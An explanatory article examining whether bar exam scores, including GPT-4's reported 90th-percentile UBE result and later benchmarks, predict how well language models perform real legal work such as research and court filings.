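# What bar exam scores failed to predict about legal AI in use

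## Bar exams, legal AI and what it means to predict

People in the United States normally have to pass a bar exam before they may practise law. In recent years, researchers and companies have given bar exam questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and published the results as evidence of legal ability. Lawyers and people representing themselves in court now use such models to look up law and draft documents, including court filings. Whether the exam results fairly predicted how well the models would do this work depends on what the exam contains, what the software does and what a lawyer promises a court.

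Two events in 2023 brought the question to public attention. On 14 March OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched GPT-4 and reported that it had scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* later disputed that ranking. In June a federal judge in New York, P. Kevin Castel, ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 over a filing that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented, according to LawSites' *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023). The lawyers had submitted the filing on 1 March, two weeks before GPT-4's launch, so an older model had invented the cases.

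### What a law licence certifies

A licence is a government agency's permission to work in an occupation. Agencies usually grant it to people who have completed some education, worked for a time under supervision and passed one or more exams, according to *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 18* (2026), a handbook chapter on testing for the professions. Licensing for American lawyers relies mainly on the education and the exam. Applicants ordinarily show their competence with a degree from an approved law school and a passing bar exam score, according to the American Bar Association's *Bar Exams*, which does not list supervised work among the usual proofs. Almost all jurisdictions also require an acceptable score on a separate ethics test of 60 multiple-choice questions, developed by the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), the non-profit organisation that writes most American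 bar exam material.

Examiners then use background information to review each applicant's character and fitness. The American Bar Association justifies this review by the harm a licensed lawyer can do. The University of San Diego's *Bar Admissions Qualifications* warns prospective students that every US jurisdiction has character and fitness requirements.

Lawyers' duties continue after admission. Most states require them to keep taking courses, and state authorities can suspend or disbar those who break the profession's rules of conduct. Federal courts also have inherent power to supervise and discipline the lawyers who appear before them, as Richmond explains in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (2025). A client who hires a lawyer therefore relies on more than an exam result, including years of study, a background check and the lawyer's wish to keep the licence, none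 of which comes with a language model's exam result.

Even for people, it is not entirely clear what a bar exam result certifies. NCBE designed its main exam to test knowledge and skills that every lawyer should demonstrate before getting a licence. But *Building a Better Bar*, a study of minimum competence, objects that in more than a century of bar exams nobody had settled on an evidence-based definition of minimum competence. Without one, nobody can know whether the exam measures competence or merely keeps people out.

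### The Uniform Bar Exam

In 2025, 39 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands used the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), and 46,885 candidates took it, according to NCBE's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*. The exam has three parts and takes two days, and candidates can transfer their scores between these jurisdictions.

| Part | Weight | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) | 50% | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours |
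| Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) | 30% | Six essays on hypothetical facts | 3 hours |
| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 20% | Two practical assignments using supplied facts and law | 3 hours |

Of the 200 MBE questions, 175 are scored, 25 in each of seven subjects such as contracts, torts and evidence. The other 25 are trial questions, which candidates cannot tell from the scored ones. Candidates pick the best of four answers to each question, normally under generally accepted legal principles rather than the law of a particular state. They lose no points for a wrong answer, according to NCBE's *Preparing for the MBE*, so guessing is better than leaving a question blank. Blind guessing would get one question in four right on average.

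MEE candidates have 30 minutes for each essay. They identify the legal issues in a set of facts, separate the relevant material from the rest and write a reasoned analysis using principles they already know. The main difference from the MBE, according to NCBE's *The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE)*, is that candidates must show they can communicate in writing.

The MPT comes closest to the work of a law office. In a memorandum, a fictional supervising attorney assigns the candidate a task, such as writing a letter to a client, a persuasive brief or a contract provision. The candidate gets a "File" of documents containing the facts, some of them irrelevant or contradictory, and a "Library" of cases, statutes or rules, some of which may also be irrelevant. The Library contains all the law the candidate needs, according to NCBE's *Preparing for the MPT*.

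None of these three parts requires candidates to find the law themselves. The MBE and MEE rely on memory, and the MPT comes with a complete packet. Candidates don't have to establish that a case exists or that no later court has overruled it, which is the step where the New York lawyers failed. The exam's successor, the NextGen UBE, partly fills this gap. According to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), it covers legal research as one of seven skills, and 2,640 candidates in ten jurisdictions completed its first administration in July 2026. The older exam, which GPT-4 passed in simulation, runs until February 2028.

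Each jurisdiction grades its own candidates' essays and practical assignments. NCBE scores the MBE, converts the written marks to the same scale and reports a total out of 400. Because the two parts are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Where the pass mark is 266, for example, a candidate with 150 of the 200 MBE points needs only 116 of the 200 for writing. Jurisdictions choose their own pass marks, between 260 and 270. According to NCBE's *UBE Minimum Scores*, eighteen jurisdictions, including Texas and Pennsylvania, require 270, and thirteen, including New York and Illinois, require 266. The mean score in July 2025 was 285.5, enough to pass everywhere. In February, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing, it was 260.0, equal to the lowest pass mark.

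### Language models and legal AI

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next word or word fragment and adjusting its internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable. A trained model given the words "a claim in negligence requires duty, breach, causation and" will assign a high probability to "damages". It produces a long answer in the same way, one fragment at a time. Unless a developer has connected it to a search system, it doesn't look anything up as it writes and can reproduce only the law that training has encoded in its internal numbers.

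The output can be fluent, confident and false, which is usually called hallucination. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a university's announcement of the exam result, explained hallucination as the confident assertion of wrong answers that have no basis in reality. Others also include statements whose cited source exists but does not support them, so a hallucination rate means little without its definition. For legal work, it helps to distinguish fabricated citations, which refer to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist, from misgrounded citations, which refer to a real source that does not support the statement. Misgrounded citations can be harder to catch, because a reader who only looks up the case will find it.

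"Legal AI" covers several kinds of product built on language models. General chatbots such as ChatGPT take questions on any subject from anyone. Research tools draw on legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, the best known in the United States. These tools typically use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and the model then writes an answer from the passages found. Drafting assistants help write documents, for instance by proposing contract clauses or producing a first draft of a brief. These categories overlap, since some research tools also draft documents and some chatbots can search the web.

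An exam score measures how a model performs under test conditions. Lawyers use models through products, to which vendors may have added a search system, standing instructions and links to sources. Two products that run on the same model can therefore differ in how often they err, so the score of the model alone is not enough to predict how either will perform.

### What a signature on a court filing vouches for

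In civil cases in federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer, or the party if they have no lawyer, to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper. By presenting the paper, the signer certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay, and that its legal contentions rest on existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. The signer also certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation, and that its denials of the other side's claims have a reasonable basis. The signer makes these certifications "to the best of the person's knowledge, information, and belief", after an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances.

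The signing lawyer cannot delegate this duty. Richmond cites a 1989 Supreme Court decision under which a lawyer who signs a filing represents that he has personally applied his judgment. The duty is therefore the same whether the draft came from a junior colleague or a chatbot. Castel (2023) reasoned similarly in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules require lawyers to ensure the accuracy of what they file.

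Rule 11 requires reasonable inquiry, not perfection. A court must judge the signer by what the signer knew or should have known when presenting the paper. If it finds a violation, it may, but need not, impose a sanction such as a fine, payment of the opponent's legal fees or dismissal of the case. The sanction may go no further than deterrence requires. When the opposing party asks for sanctions, the signer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and the court then applies an objective standard of reasonableness. When a judge raises the matter unprompted, there is no such grace period, and Richmond reports that federal courts disagree on whether they must find bad faith before imposing sanctions. Two lawyers who cite the same invented case can therefore be treated quite differently, so the number of sanctions is a poor measure of the number of errors.

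### What an exam score might predict

In testing, criterion validity is how well a test score predicts a separately measured outcome. *The Purpose of the Bar Exam* (Case, 2009) gives first-year grades as a clear outcome for the law school admission test, and ratings of job performance as one for an employment test. Case did not think the bar exam could reasonably aim to predict later success as a lawyer, partly because competence in practice would first have to be defined and measured. In announcing GPT-4's result, however, Illinois Tech presented the score as proof that an AI program could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans".

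*Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* gives reasons to doubt that bar exam scores predict how well a model will do legal work. The UBE covers general principles rather than the law of any particular jurisdiction, and its tasks, especially the multiple-choice questions, do not resemble lawyers' daily work. These objections apply to human candidates too. Another applies only to models, which have trained on a vast body of text and so in effect sit an open-book version of an exam that people sit closed-book. A person who can analyse a contracts problem from memory has also usually learned in law school to look up a case before citing it, but we have no reason to assume that a language model that can do the first can also do the second.

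How much all this matters depends on what the score is meant to predict. The least demanding use is to rank models, by predicting that a model that beats another on the exam will also do better legal work. Researchers can test this by giving many models both kinds of task and checking whether the scores rise together. When the legal work is the analysis of real cases, this association is called exam-to-case transfer. A strong association would help a law firm choose between two models but would not show whether either was good enough to use. For example, three models might score 60%, 70% and 80% on an exam and give wrong answers to 30%, 20% and 10% of research questions. If each of those error rates were ten times lower, the exam would rank the models just as well, but relying on them would be far safer.

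A lawyer cannot convert a model's exam score into an error rate on real tasks. A model that gets 75% of multiple-choice questions right will not necessarily make errors in 25% of memoranda, because a client's problem does not come with four possible answers. An exam candidate can also lose a large share of the points and still pass, whereas one invented case can discredit a whole filing. If each citation in a brief has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, then a brief with 30 citations has a 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, chance of containing at least one false citation.

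It is even harder to predict what happens when a lawyer or litigant uses the model, because that depends on how people behave. A fabricated citation reaches a judge only if no one removes it first. The number of defective filings is roughly the number of filings people prepare with AI, times the share of those drafts that contain an error, times the share of faulty drafts that are filed uncorrected. This total can rise even as models improve, if use grows faster than errors decline or if better drafts lead people to check less. The exam score itself may affect how people use these tools. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* warns that inflated estimates of ability may lead lawyers and non-lawyers to rely on them when they should not. Self-represented litigants are especially exposed, because they make the same Rule 11 certification as lawyers when they sign a filing but usually lack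 the training to check it.

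## How GPT-4's bar exam score was produced and re-examined

Researchers outside OpenAI ran the simulated exam on an early version of GPT-4. Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor at Illinois Tech, and Michael Bommarito worked with two colleagues from Casetext, a legal AI company. They describe the test in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2024), the journal paper behind the university's announcement.

In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), Katz and Bommarito had already reported that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored an average of about 17 percentage points below human candidates on multiple-choice bar questions. They predicted that a model could pass this part of the exam within 18 months. GPT-4 did so about three months later.

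### How the researchers ran the exam

For the MBE, the multiple-choice half of the exam, the researchers used a full-length practice test that NCBE had assembled from questions in earlier exams. OpenAI checked that the questions were not in GPT-4's training data. A program sent the model one question at a time, with instructions to answer as if taking the bar exam and to rank its three best choices. In half of the runs, the model was also told to justify its answer and cite a legal authority. The researchers tried three settings of "temperature", which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words, and ran each combination of prompt and temperature three times, for 18 runs.

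GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the questions correctly on average, against 49.2% for an early version of ChatGPT and 68.0% for students on NCBE's own practice platform. Its scores ranged from 61.1% in civil procedure to 88.1% in contracts. It did worse than the students in constitutional law and torts.

The written questions were the six MEE essays and two MPT assignments from the July 2022 bar exam. The researchers helped the model a little by changing the format. They had found that GPT-4 gave more detailed answers when it saw one subquestion at a time, so they split up the essay questions and lightly reworded each part as a complete sentence. They also split up the MPT assignments and moved the instructions to the end, after the supplied facts and law.

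Two of the paper's four authors, a tenured law professor and a lawyer licensed in several jurisdictions, marked the answers. They compared each one with real candidates' answers that state examiners had published as good examples, then agreed on a mark out of six. As a check, they showed selected answers to other lawyers, whose assessments were at least as favourable. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the MPT. Most jurisdictions treat a 4 as passing. Its substantive errors included misapplying the Rule Against Perpetuities, an old limit on how far into the future an owner can control property, which many law students also get wrong, and miscalculating how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust.

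### From marks to 297 points

On a conversion chart based on NCBE data, GPT-4's roughly 151 correct answers out of 200 correspond to 157 or 158 MBE points. The points for the written parts match a simple proportion, since 4.2/6 of the 120 essay points is 84 and 4.2/6 of the 80 MPT points is 56. The paper's total is 157 + 84 + 56 = 297.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 298 instead. The written score is 140 in both versions, so the difference is a single MBE point and has no practical importance.

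The proportional conversion is a rougher approximation. In a real exam, examiners rescale the written marks so that their average and spread resemble those of the MBE scores. A mark of 4.2 is therefore worth more when other candidates wrote badly than when they wrote well. GPT-4 did not sit the exam alongside other candidates, so its 140 points cannot reflect how well they wrote.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

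OpenAI placed GPT-4's score in the top 10% and GPT-3.5's score of 213 in the bottom 10%. It cited official score distributions for other exams, but none of its sources contained one for the UBE. NCBE does not publish UBE percentiles.

The 90th-percentile figure probably came from a footnote in the March 2023 draft of Katz and Bommarito's paper. The footnote mentioned a percentile chart from a recent exam, and GPT-4's score would approach the 90th percentile on that chart. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the chart came from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam. Illinois did not yet use the UBE, but it published percentiles for its similar exam, which people used to estimate UBE percentiles unofficially.

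February was a poor choice of month because most February candidates are repeating the exam, and repeat candidates tend to score much lower than first-time candidates. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The state's 2019 chart shows a median UBE score of about 264 in February and about 282 in July. GPT-4 may well have beaten 90% of the February group, but few readers of "the top 10% of test takers" would have had that group in mind.

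OpenAI's other results also gave reason to doubt the bar exam score. GPT-4 gained 80 percentile points over GPT-3.5 on the bar exam but only 40 on the LSAT, the law school admission test, and none on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. The large gain on the bar exam was surprising because half of that exam is writing.

### Comparing GPT-4 with other candidates

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described these problems in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* and calculated percentiles for other comparison groups. He first accepted GPT-4's reported score and looked it up on an Illinois percentile chart for the July exam, when most candidates are first-time takers. That put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile.

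Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeating the exam. Martínez told the New York State Bar Association that the most accurate comparison seemed to be with first-time candidates (*Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*). No published chart covers that group, so he estimated its scores by assuming that they follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. This required only the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean.

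First-time candidates average 143.8 on the MBE. Because examiners scale the written parts to match, Martínez doubled this to get a mean total of 287.6. He then worked out the standard deviation, σ, from New York's pass mark and its pass rate for first-time candidates:

σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the number of standard deviations between them, calculated from the share of candidates who fail. New York's pass mark of 266 is 21.6 points below the mean. Martínez's results imply that about 26% of first-time candidates scored below the pass mark. On a bell curve, that puts it 0.64 standard deviations below the mean, so one standard deviation is 21.6 / 0.64, or about 34 points. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, or 0.31 standard deviations, and about 62% of candidates would score lower.

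To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed all scores below 270, the most common pass mark. On the same curve, about 30% of first-time candidates score below 270, and another 32% score between 270 and GPT-4's 298. GPT-4 therefore scored higher than 32 of every 70 who pass, or a little over 45%.

| Comparison group | Total | MBE | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
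| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4's total score at the 48th percentile of the last group, but the body of his paper puts it at the 45th. The calculation supports the 45th, and his table gives the 48th for a score of 300, slightly more than GPT-4 received. The abstract of his preprint also has the 48th, and an earlier version of the paper estimated the standard deviation differently, so the higher figure may not have been updated when the paper was revised.

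The 15th percentile for writing is less certain than it looks in the table. To get it, Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, half of 270, but some of these people pass because they did well on the MBE. Including them would probably raise GPT-4's percentile a little, though it would still be well below the median.

### Checking the score itself

All these percentiles depend on GPT-4's score of 298 being correct. Martínez checked the MBE half of that score by repeating the experiment with more temperature settings and more runs, 50 in total. GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, almost exactly the original result.

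He also found that GPT-4's score depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% right, or about 150 scaled points, when the prompt simply asked it to answer the question. It got 79.5%, or about 164 points, when the prompt included sample questions with worked answers. Those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates. Even with the simpler prompt, GPT-4 would have scored about 290 in total and passed everywhere.

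The written score is harder to defend, because the marking differed from that of a real bar exam in several ways:

- NCBE gives its graders detailed guidance on the issues each question raises and on how to tell better answers from worse ones. The researchers reported using no such rubric. Their sample answers came from Maryland, whose examiners described them as neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones, so it is unclear what mark an equally good answer should get.
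- Real graders receive training in the marking scheme. The two authors were legal experts but did not report any experience of grading bar exams.
- Real graders first mark 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, to make sure that they apply the same standard. The two authors knew that they were marking a language model's work, and had no comparable set of human answers to mark alongside it.

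Two of the paper's four authors worked for a company that stood to benefit from confidence in legal AI. None of this shows that the authors marked too generously. They wrote that they had tried to be conservative, acknowledged that they could not reproduce the official process, and published the answers for others to judge. The independent lawyers' marks offer some reassurance too, but those lawyers saw only selected answers and, as far as the paper shows, had no rubric either.

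Katz and Bommarito rejected Martínez's conclusion. They told Reuters that the 90th percentile was a conservative estimate, because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. These reasons do not answer the main objection. Throwing out high essay scores would not make February's candidates a representative group, and the July chart that Martínez used was from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic. Both sides agreed that any percentile is hard to calculate because score distributions are not published.

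### How later models do on bar exams

Few published UBE results exist for newer models. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, developed for legal and other professional work. The model averaged 68.4% across MBE questions and two other academic legal tests, or 70.7% when it drew on several attempts at each answer. These averages cannot be compared with GPT-4's 75.7% on the MBE, because the other two tests may be harder.

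Results from other exams suggest that multiple-choice questions are no longer a good way to determine which leading model is best. In India, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on all four objective legal exams in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), including two for judicial posts in Delhi. Models also scored similarly well on the LSAT, which tests reasoning and reading rather than legal knowledge. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), five models answered between 97.3% and 98.4% of 633 logical reasoning questions correctly on the first attempt, a difference of about seven questions between the best and worst.

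The Japanese bar exam may be an exception. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports that a small model specialised in Japanese law scored 129 points on the 2024 multiple-choice papers, compared with roughly 115 to 118 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and 94.7 for a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training. This ranking is only rough because the scores come from different set-ups and it is unclear whether Gemini and o3 could look up the law.

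Scores on written exams still differ widely between models. *GPBam* (2026) had 32 models write full legal opinions on German public law cases. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.1, but the third-placed model scored only 43.8 and the median was 30.2. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), legal experts marked answers to the exam's writing task, and the average was 25.6 out of 100. That study used GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models. But it is a reason not to assume that a model that passes one country's written exam would pass another's.

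As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a language model's score on the NextGen UBE. Washington state had to scrap its sitting in the exam's first administration, and NCBE has since contributed $50,000 to a fund to reimburse candidates (Hill, 2026, *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*). Any early percentile for a model would compare it with candidates from a single sitting, which is another reason to report the score itself and say exactly who is in the comparison group.

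### What correcting the percentile changes

GPT-4's pass is much more secure than its percentile rank. It scored 158 on the MBE, so it needed 112 on the written section to reach 270, the highest pass mark now in use. Under the researchers' proportional conversion, 112 corresponds to an average mark of about 3.4 out of six. The pass would be wrong only if they had marked its answers too high by 0.8 each, and Martínez accepted that only wildly inaccurate marking could produce an error that large.

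A much smaller error would change the rank. Martínez calculated that losing nine points on the written parts would drop GPT-4's writing from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time candidates. Nine points is about a quarter of a mark on the six-point scale, and two reasonable graders might easily differ by that much. Nobody appears to have settled the matter by having trained bar graders mark GPT-4's answers blind, mixed in with real candidates' answers.

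The correction still makes the result look much less impressive. GPT-4 did well on multiple-choice questions but slightly below average in writing, and it did not outperform nine in ten aspiring lawyers. Its improvement over GPT-3.5 remains remarkable, from about the 2nd to the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates. But the lower percentile does not explain why language models invent cases, because the exam included no legal research and even a true 90th-percentile score would not have measured that skill.

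## Whether exam scores carry over to legal work

The case for trusting a bar exam depends on inferring from a sample of skills how candidates would do across a broader set. Susan Case, then director of testing at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, acknowledged in its magazine, The Bar Examiner, that the exam does not cover every skill a new lawyer needs.

Using an exam score to predict how well someone will practise law requires three inferences. A candidate who answers the sampled questions well probably knows the rest of the law the exam covers. Someone who knows that law has probably also picked up related skills the exam leaves out, such as research. And someone with the knowledge and the skills will probably use them at work, unless disorganisation, alcohol or dishonesty gets in the way. Case listed such traits as reasons a lawyer who knows enough may still perform badly.

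NCBE's evidence mostly concerns the first step. Outside experts review the questions, and scores on the different parts of the exam correlate with one another, with law school grades and with LSAT scores. Case doubted that researchers could test the later steps, because people who fail the exam never practise, so nobody can observe how they would have done. If many licensed lawyers performed poorly, the exam might be unsound, or the pass mark might be too low.

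*Building a Better Bar* tried to supply the missing definition of minimum competence. It drew on two years of research and 50 focus groups to identify twelve interlocking "building blocks", according to IAALS, the institute that published it. Its lead author and two colleagues have since argued that a two-day written exam cannot test whether someone can negotiate, counsel clients, investigate facts or research an unfamiliar question (Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman, *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*). The public relies on candidates having learned those skills elsewhere.

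### Exam scores and the work of human lawyers

The most direct evidence comes from *Putting the Bar to the Test*, which compared Nevada lawyers' scores on their first attempt at the bar exam with ratings of their skills. Of the 1,414 lawyers contacted, all of whom had recently joined the state's bar, 524 took part. They named supervisors, peers and a judge who knew their work. These raters scored them from 1 to 5 on 26 skills, using descriptions of what a lawyer at each level would do.

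Lawyers with higher exam scores received only slightly better ratings. With adjustment for age, gender, race and time since the exam, a score one standard deviation higher corresponded to ratings about 0.2 points higher from judges, 0.1 points higher from supervisors and no higher from peers. On its own, the exam score explained at most 12% of the variation in any group's ratings (a correlation of about 0.35). The MPT, the part most like office work, explained at most 3%, compared with up to 10% for the multiple-choice MBE.

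The study is limited because the lawyers chose their own raters and almost all the ratings fell between 3 and 5, which leaves little variation for any exam to predict. It has still been influential, and UC Law SF (2025), where two of its authors work, credits it with spurring reform. *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering* (Weatherford, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the Nevada Supreme Court approved a new licensing exam that includes supervised practice.

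Studies disagree about whether lawyers with lower bar scores are disciplined more often. In *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, Anderson and Muller (2019) collected the public records of 240,707 California lawyers. They had no individual bar scores, so they estimated them from the LSAT figures of each lawyer's law school. They found more discipline among lawyers with lower estimated scores, but did not claim that low scores cause misconduct. By their estimate, a lawyer who scored 1440 out of 2000, then the state's pass mark, had an 8.8% chance of discipline over a 35-year career, while a lawyer who scored 1330 would have a 19% chance. Discipline rates also differed by admission date. After 35 years, about 9.1% of lawyers admitted in June had a disciplinary record, compared with 4.7% of those admitted in December. More than half of the June group had failed the exam before, while most of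 the December group had passed the first time.

Studies that compare licensing rules rather than individual lawyers find a much weaker link between the bar exam and lawyer discipline. *Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) used data from up to 48 jurisdictions and found no relationship between the pass mark and the number of complaints, charges or disciplinary actions. Rozema's *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (2021) studied four states that let some law graduates practise without the exam until the 1980s. Lawyers licensed with and without the exam had similar rates of public discipline in their first decade, small differences after that, and modest differences after two decades. In Wisconsin, where some graduates still skip the exam, *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* found the same rate of public discipline in both groups.

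These findings can all be true, because lawyers with low scores may be disciplined more often for reasons that have little to do with what the exam measures. *Putting the Bar to the Test* notes that most discipline involves lawyers who work alone or in small firms. If weaker candidates more often end up in such jobs, their discipline rate will be higher regardless of what they know. Discipline is also a crude measure of competence, since only about one in 400 American lawyers was disciplined for unethical conduct in 2019.

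### Why studies of licensed lawyers understate the link

All the studies of individual lawyers share a statistical problem called restriction of range. They include only people who eventually passed, whose scores differ less than those of everyone who sat the exam. This narrower range weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship is strong. For example, height predicts success at basketball much less well among professional players, almost all of whom are tall, than among people in general.

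If the relationship follows a straight line with even scatter around it, the size of the effect is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all candidates, r′ is the correlation among those who became lawyers, and u is the spread of scores among the lawyers divided by the spread among all candidates. If r were 0.5 and lawyers' scores were 60% as spread out as candidates' scores, a study of lawyers would find a correlation of only 0.33.

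The Nevada researchers reduced this problem by using first-attempt scores. Of their 524 lawyers, 84 had failed the first time, and about half of those received ratings at or above the average. This is fairly good evidence that the exam ranks people near the pass mark poorly. But the study provides little evidence about people who fail badly and never qualify, and the exam's main purpose is to keep those people out.

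For human lawyers, then, the exam may work as a minimum standard, even though scores above that minimum only weakly predict how well someone does legal work. The same reasoning applies to a language model only if the three steps also hold for models.

### Where the argument breaks down for a model

The table compares the Uniform Bar Exam with some ordinary legal tasks.

| Task in practice | MBE | MEE | MPT |
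|---|---|---|---|
| Remember general legal rules | Yes | Yes | No, the exam supplies the law |
| Apply law to facts | By choosing an answer | In an essay | In a practical document |
| Write for a client, court or colleague | No | No | Yes |
| Find the governing law | No | No | No |
| Confirm that a case exists and still stands | No | No | No |
| Question a client or investigate facts | No | No | No |

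The last three rows matter less for human candidates, who have usually learned in law school to look up cases and know that inventing one is misconduct. A model can learn to predict text without opening a database or checking a reference, so its exam knowledge is weak evidence that it can do either.

Exam knowledge and practical ability can also differ in people, though usually the practical ability is stronger. *Putting the Bar to the Test* describes an experiment in which 16 practising lawyers, identified as "super lawyers", took a simulated MBE. None would have passed, and those who had practised longest got fewer questions right. They had no incentive to try hard, and 16 is a small group. Still, few people would conclude that these lawyers could not check a citation. They had forgotten some exam material but kept practical skills that the exam does not test. Anderson and Muller point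 out that disciplined lawyers who retook the California exam passed on only 37 of 360 attempts, but the experiment weakens this argument because plenty of lawyers with clean records might fail it too.

A model's bar exam score may overstate its knowledge of the law beyond the questions tested. Old bar questions circulate online with answers and commentary. If any of this material ends up in the training data (known as contamination), the model may answer those questions correctly without knowing the related law. Human candidates can memorise old questions too, but far fewer of them. Developers can search the training data for exam questions, as OpenAI did for the MBE questions it used to test GPT-4, but a search for matching text may miss reworded versions.

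A new exam gives better protection against contamination. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The researchers did not see the 2025 questions in advance. Without a search system, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 77.9% of 249 questions from earlier years and 72.0% of the 50 new ones. The other two models also did slightly worse on the new questions. Contamination could explain this, but so could chance, since GPT-4.1's drop is only about three questions in 50. The examiners also indicated that the difficulty differed between years.

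GPT-4.1's score with an elaborate search system fell much further, from 88.4% on the old exams to 74.0% on the new ones. The researchers had chosen that system because it did best on the old exams. A simpler system scored 80.7% on the old exams and 84.0% on the new ones. Even without contamination, developers can get an inflated score by choosing the design that does best on past exams.

### LegalScope's direct test

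A new exam would still leave the problem of construct validity, which is whether a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In *LEGALSCOPE*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that uses expert-reviewed cases to measure whether exam performance carries over to legal cases. They compared nine earlier legal benchmarks and found that none had done this.

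The exam part of LegalScope has 861 questions, of which 603 come from the United States, 94 from China, 86 from the United Kingdom and 78 from Australia. The other part has 276 prompts based on 56 Chinese court judgments. Each prompt gives the model a short account of the facts and a legal issue, and asks for two paragraphs supporting or opposing the court's decision. Every issue appears once in each form, so a model cannot do well just by guessing who won. The model is not allowed to search and does not see which laws the court cited, so it has to choose the relevant law from memory.

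An automatic grader based on GPT-5.5 compared the exam answers with reference answers. It marked the case answers on citation relevance (whether the cited law addressed the issue), constraint extraction (whether the answer kept to the supplied facts and instructions) and argument validity (whether the conclusion followed). The researchers tested 28 "model groups", counting some models more than once at different settings.

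Models that did well on the exams usually did well on the cases. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, was 0.817, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 0.708. These estimates are very uncertain because there were so few models, and the 95% interval for the Pearson correlation runs from 0.56 to 0.93.

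At face value, exam scores explain about two thirds of the variation in the models' case scores, compared with at most 12% of the variation in the Nevada lawyers' ratings. This doesn't mean that exams suit models better than people, because the Nevada study compared licensed lawyers on their work in real jobs, while LegalScope compared models' scores on two written tests. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 31.6 out of 100 on the cases, to GPT-5.5 High, which scored 92.8, so almost any test of ability would separate the top from the bottom.

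Han and colleagues published every model's average scores, so the correlation can be recalculated for a narrower range of models. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the Pearson correlation falls to 0.72. Among the 14 model groups with the highest exam scores, it is only about 0.25. The automatic grader may explain some of that drop, because it agreed with lawyers much less on the cases than on the exams. But the pattern is similar in human marks for a small sample of the answers, with a correlation of about 0.70 across all the models and 0.42 among the top 14. Fourteen groups are too few for a precise estimate, but exam scores are unlikely to help a law firm much in choosing between leading models.

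Some direct comparisons make the same point. The differences below are in points out of 100.

| Comparison | Exam | Real cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 minus DeepSeek V3.2 | +5.7 | −1.5 |
| Grok 4.5 minus Grok 4.3 | 0.0 | +10.2 |
| GPT-5.5 High minus GPT-5.5 Medium | +8.3 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 High minus GPT-5.4 Mini | +2.4 | +9.9 |

The two Grok models had identical exam scores, but the newer one scored 14.9 points higher on citation relevance. Of the two DeepSeek models, the one with the higher exam score did slightly worse on the cases.

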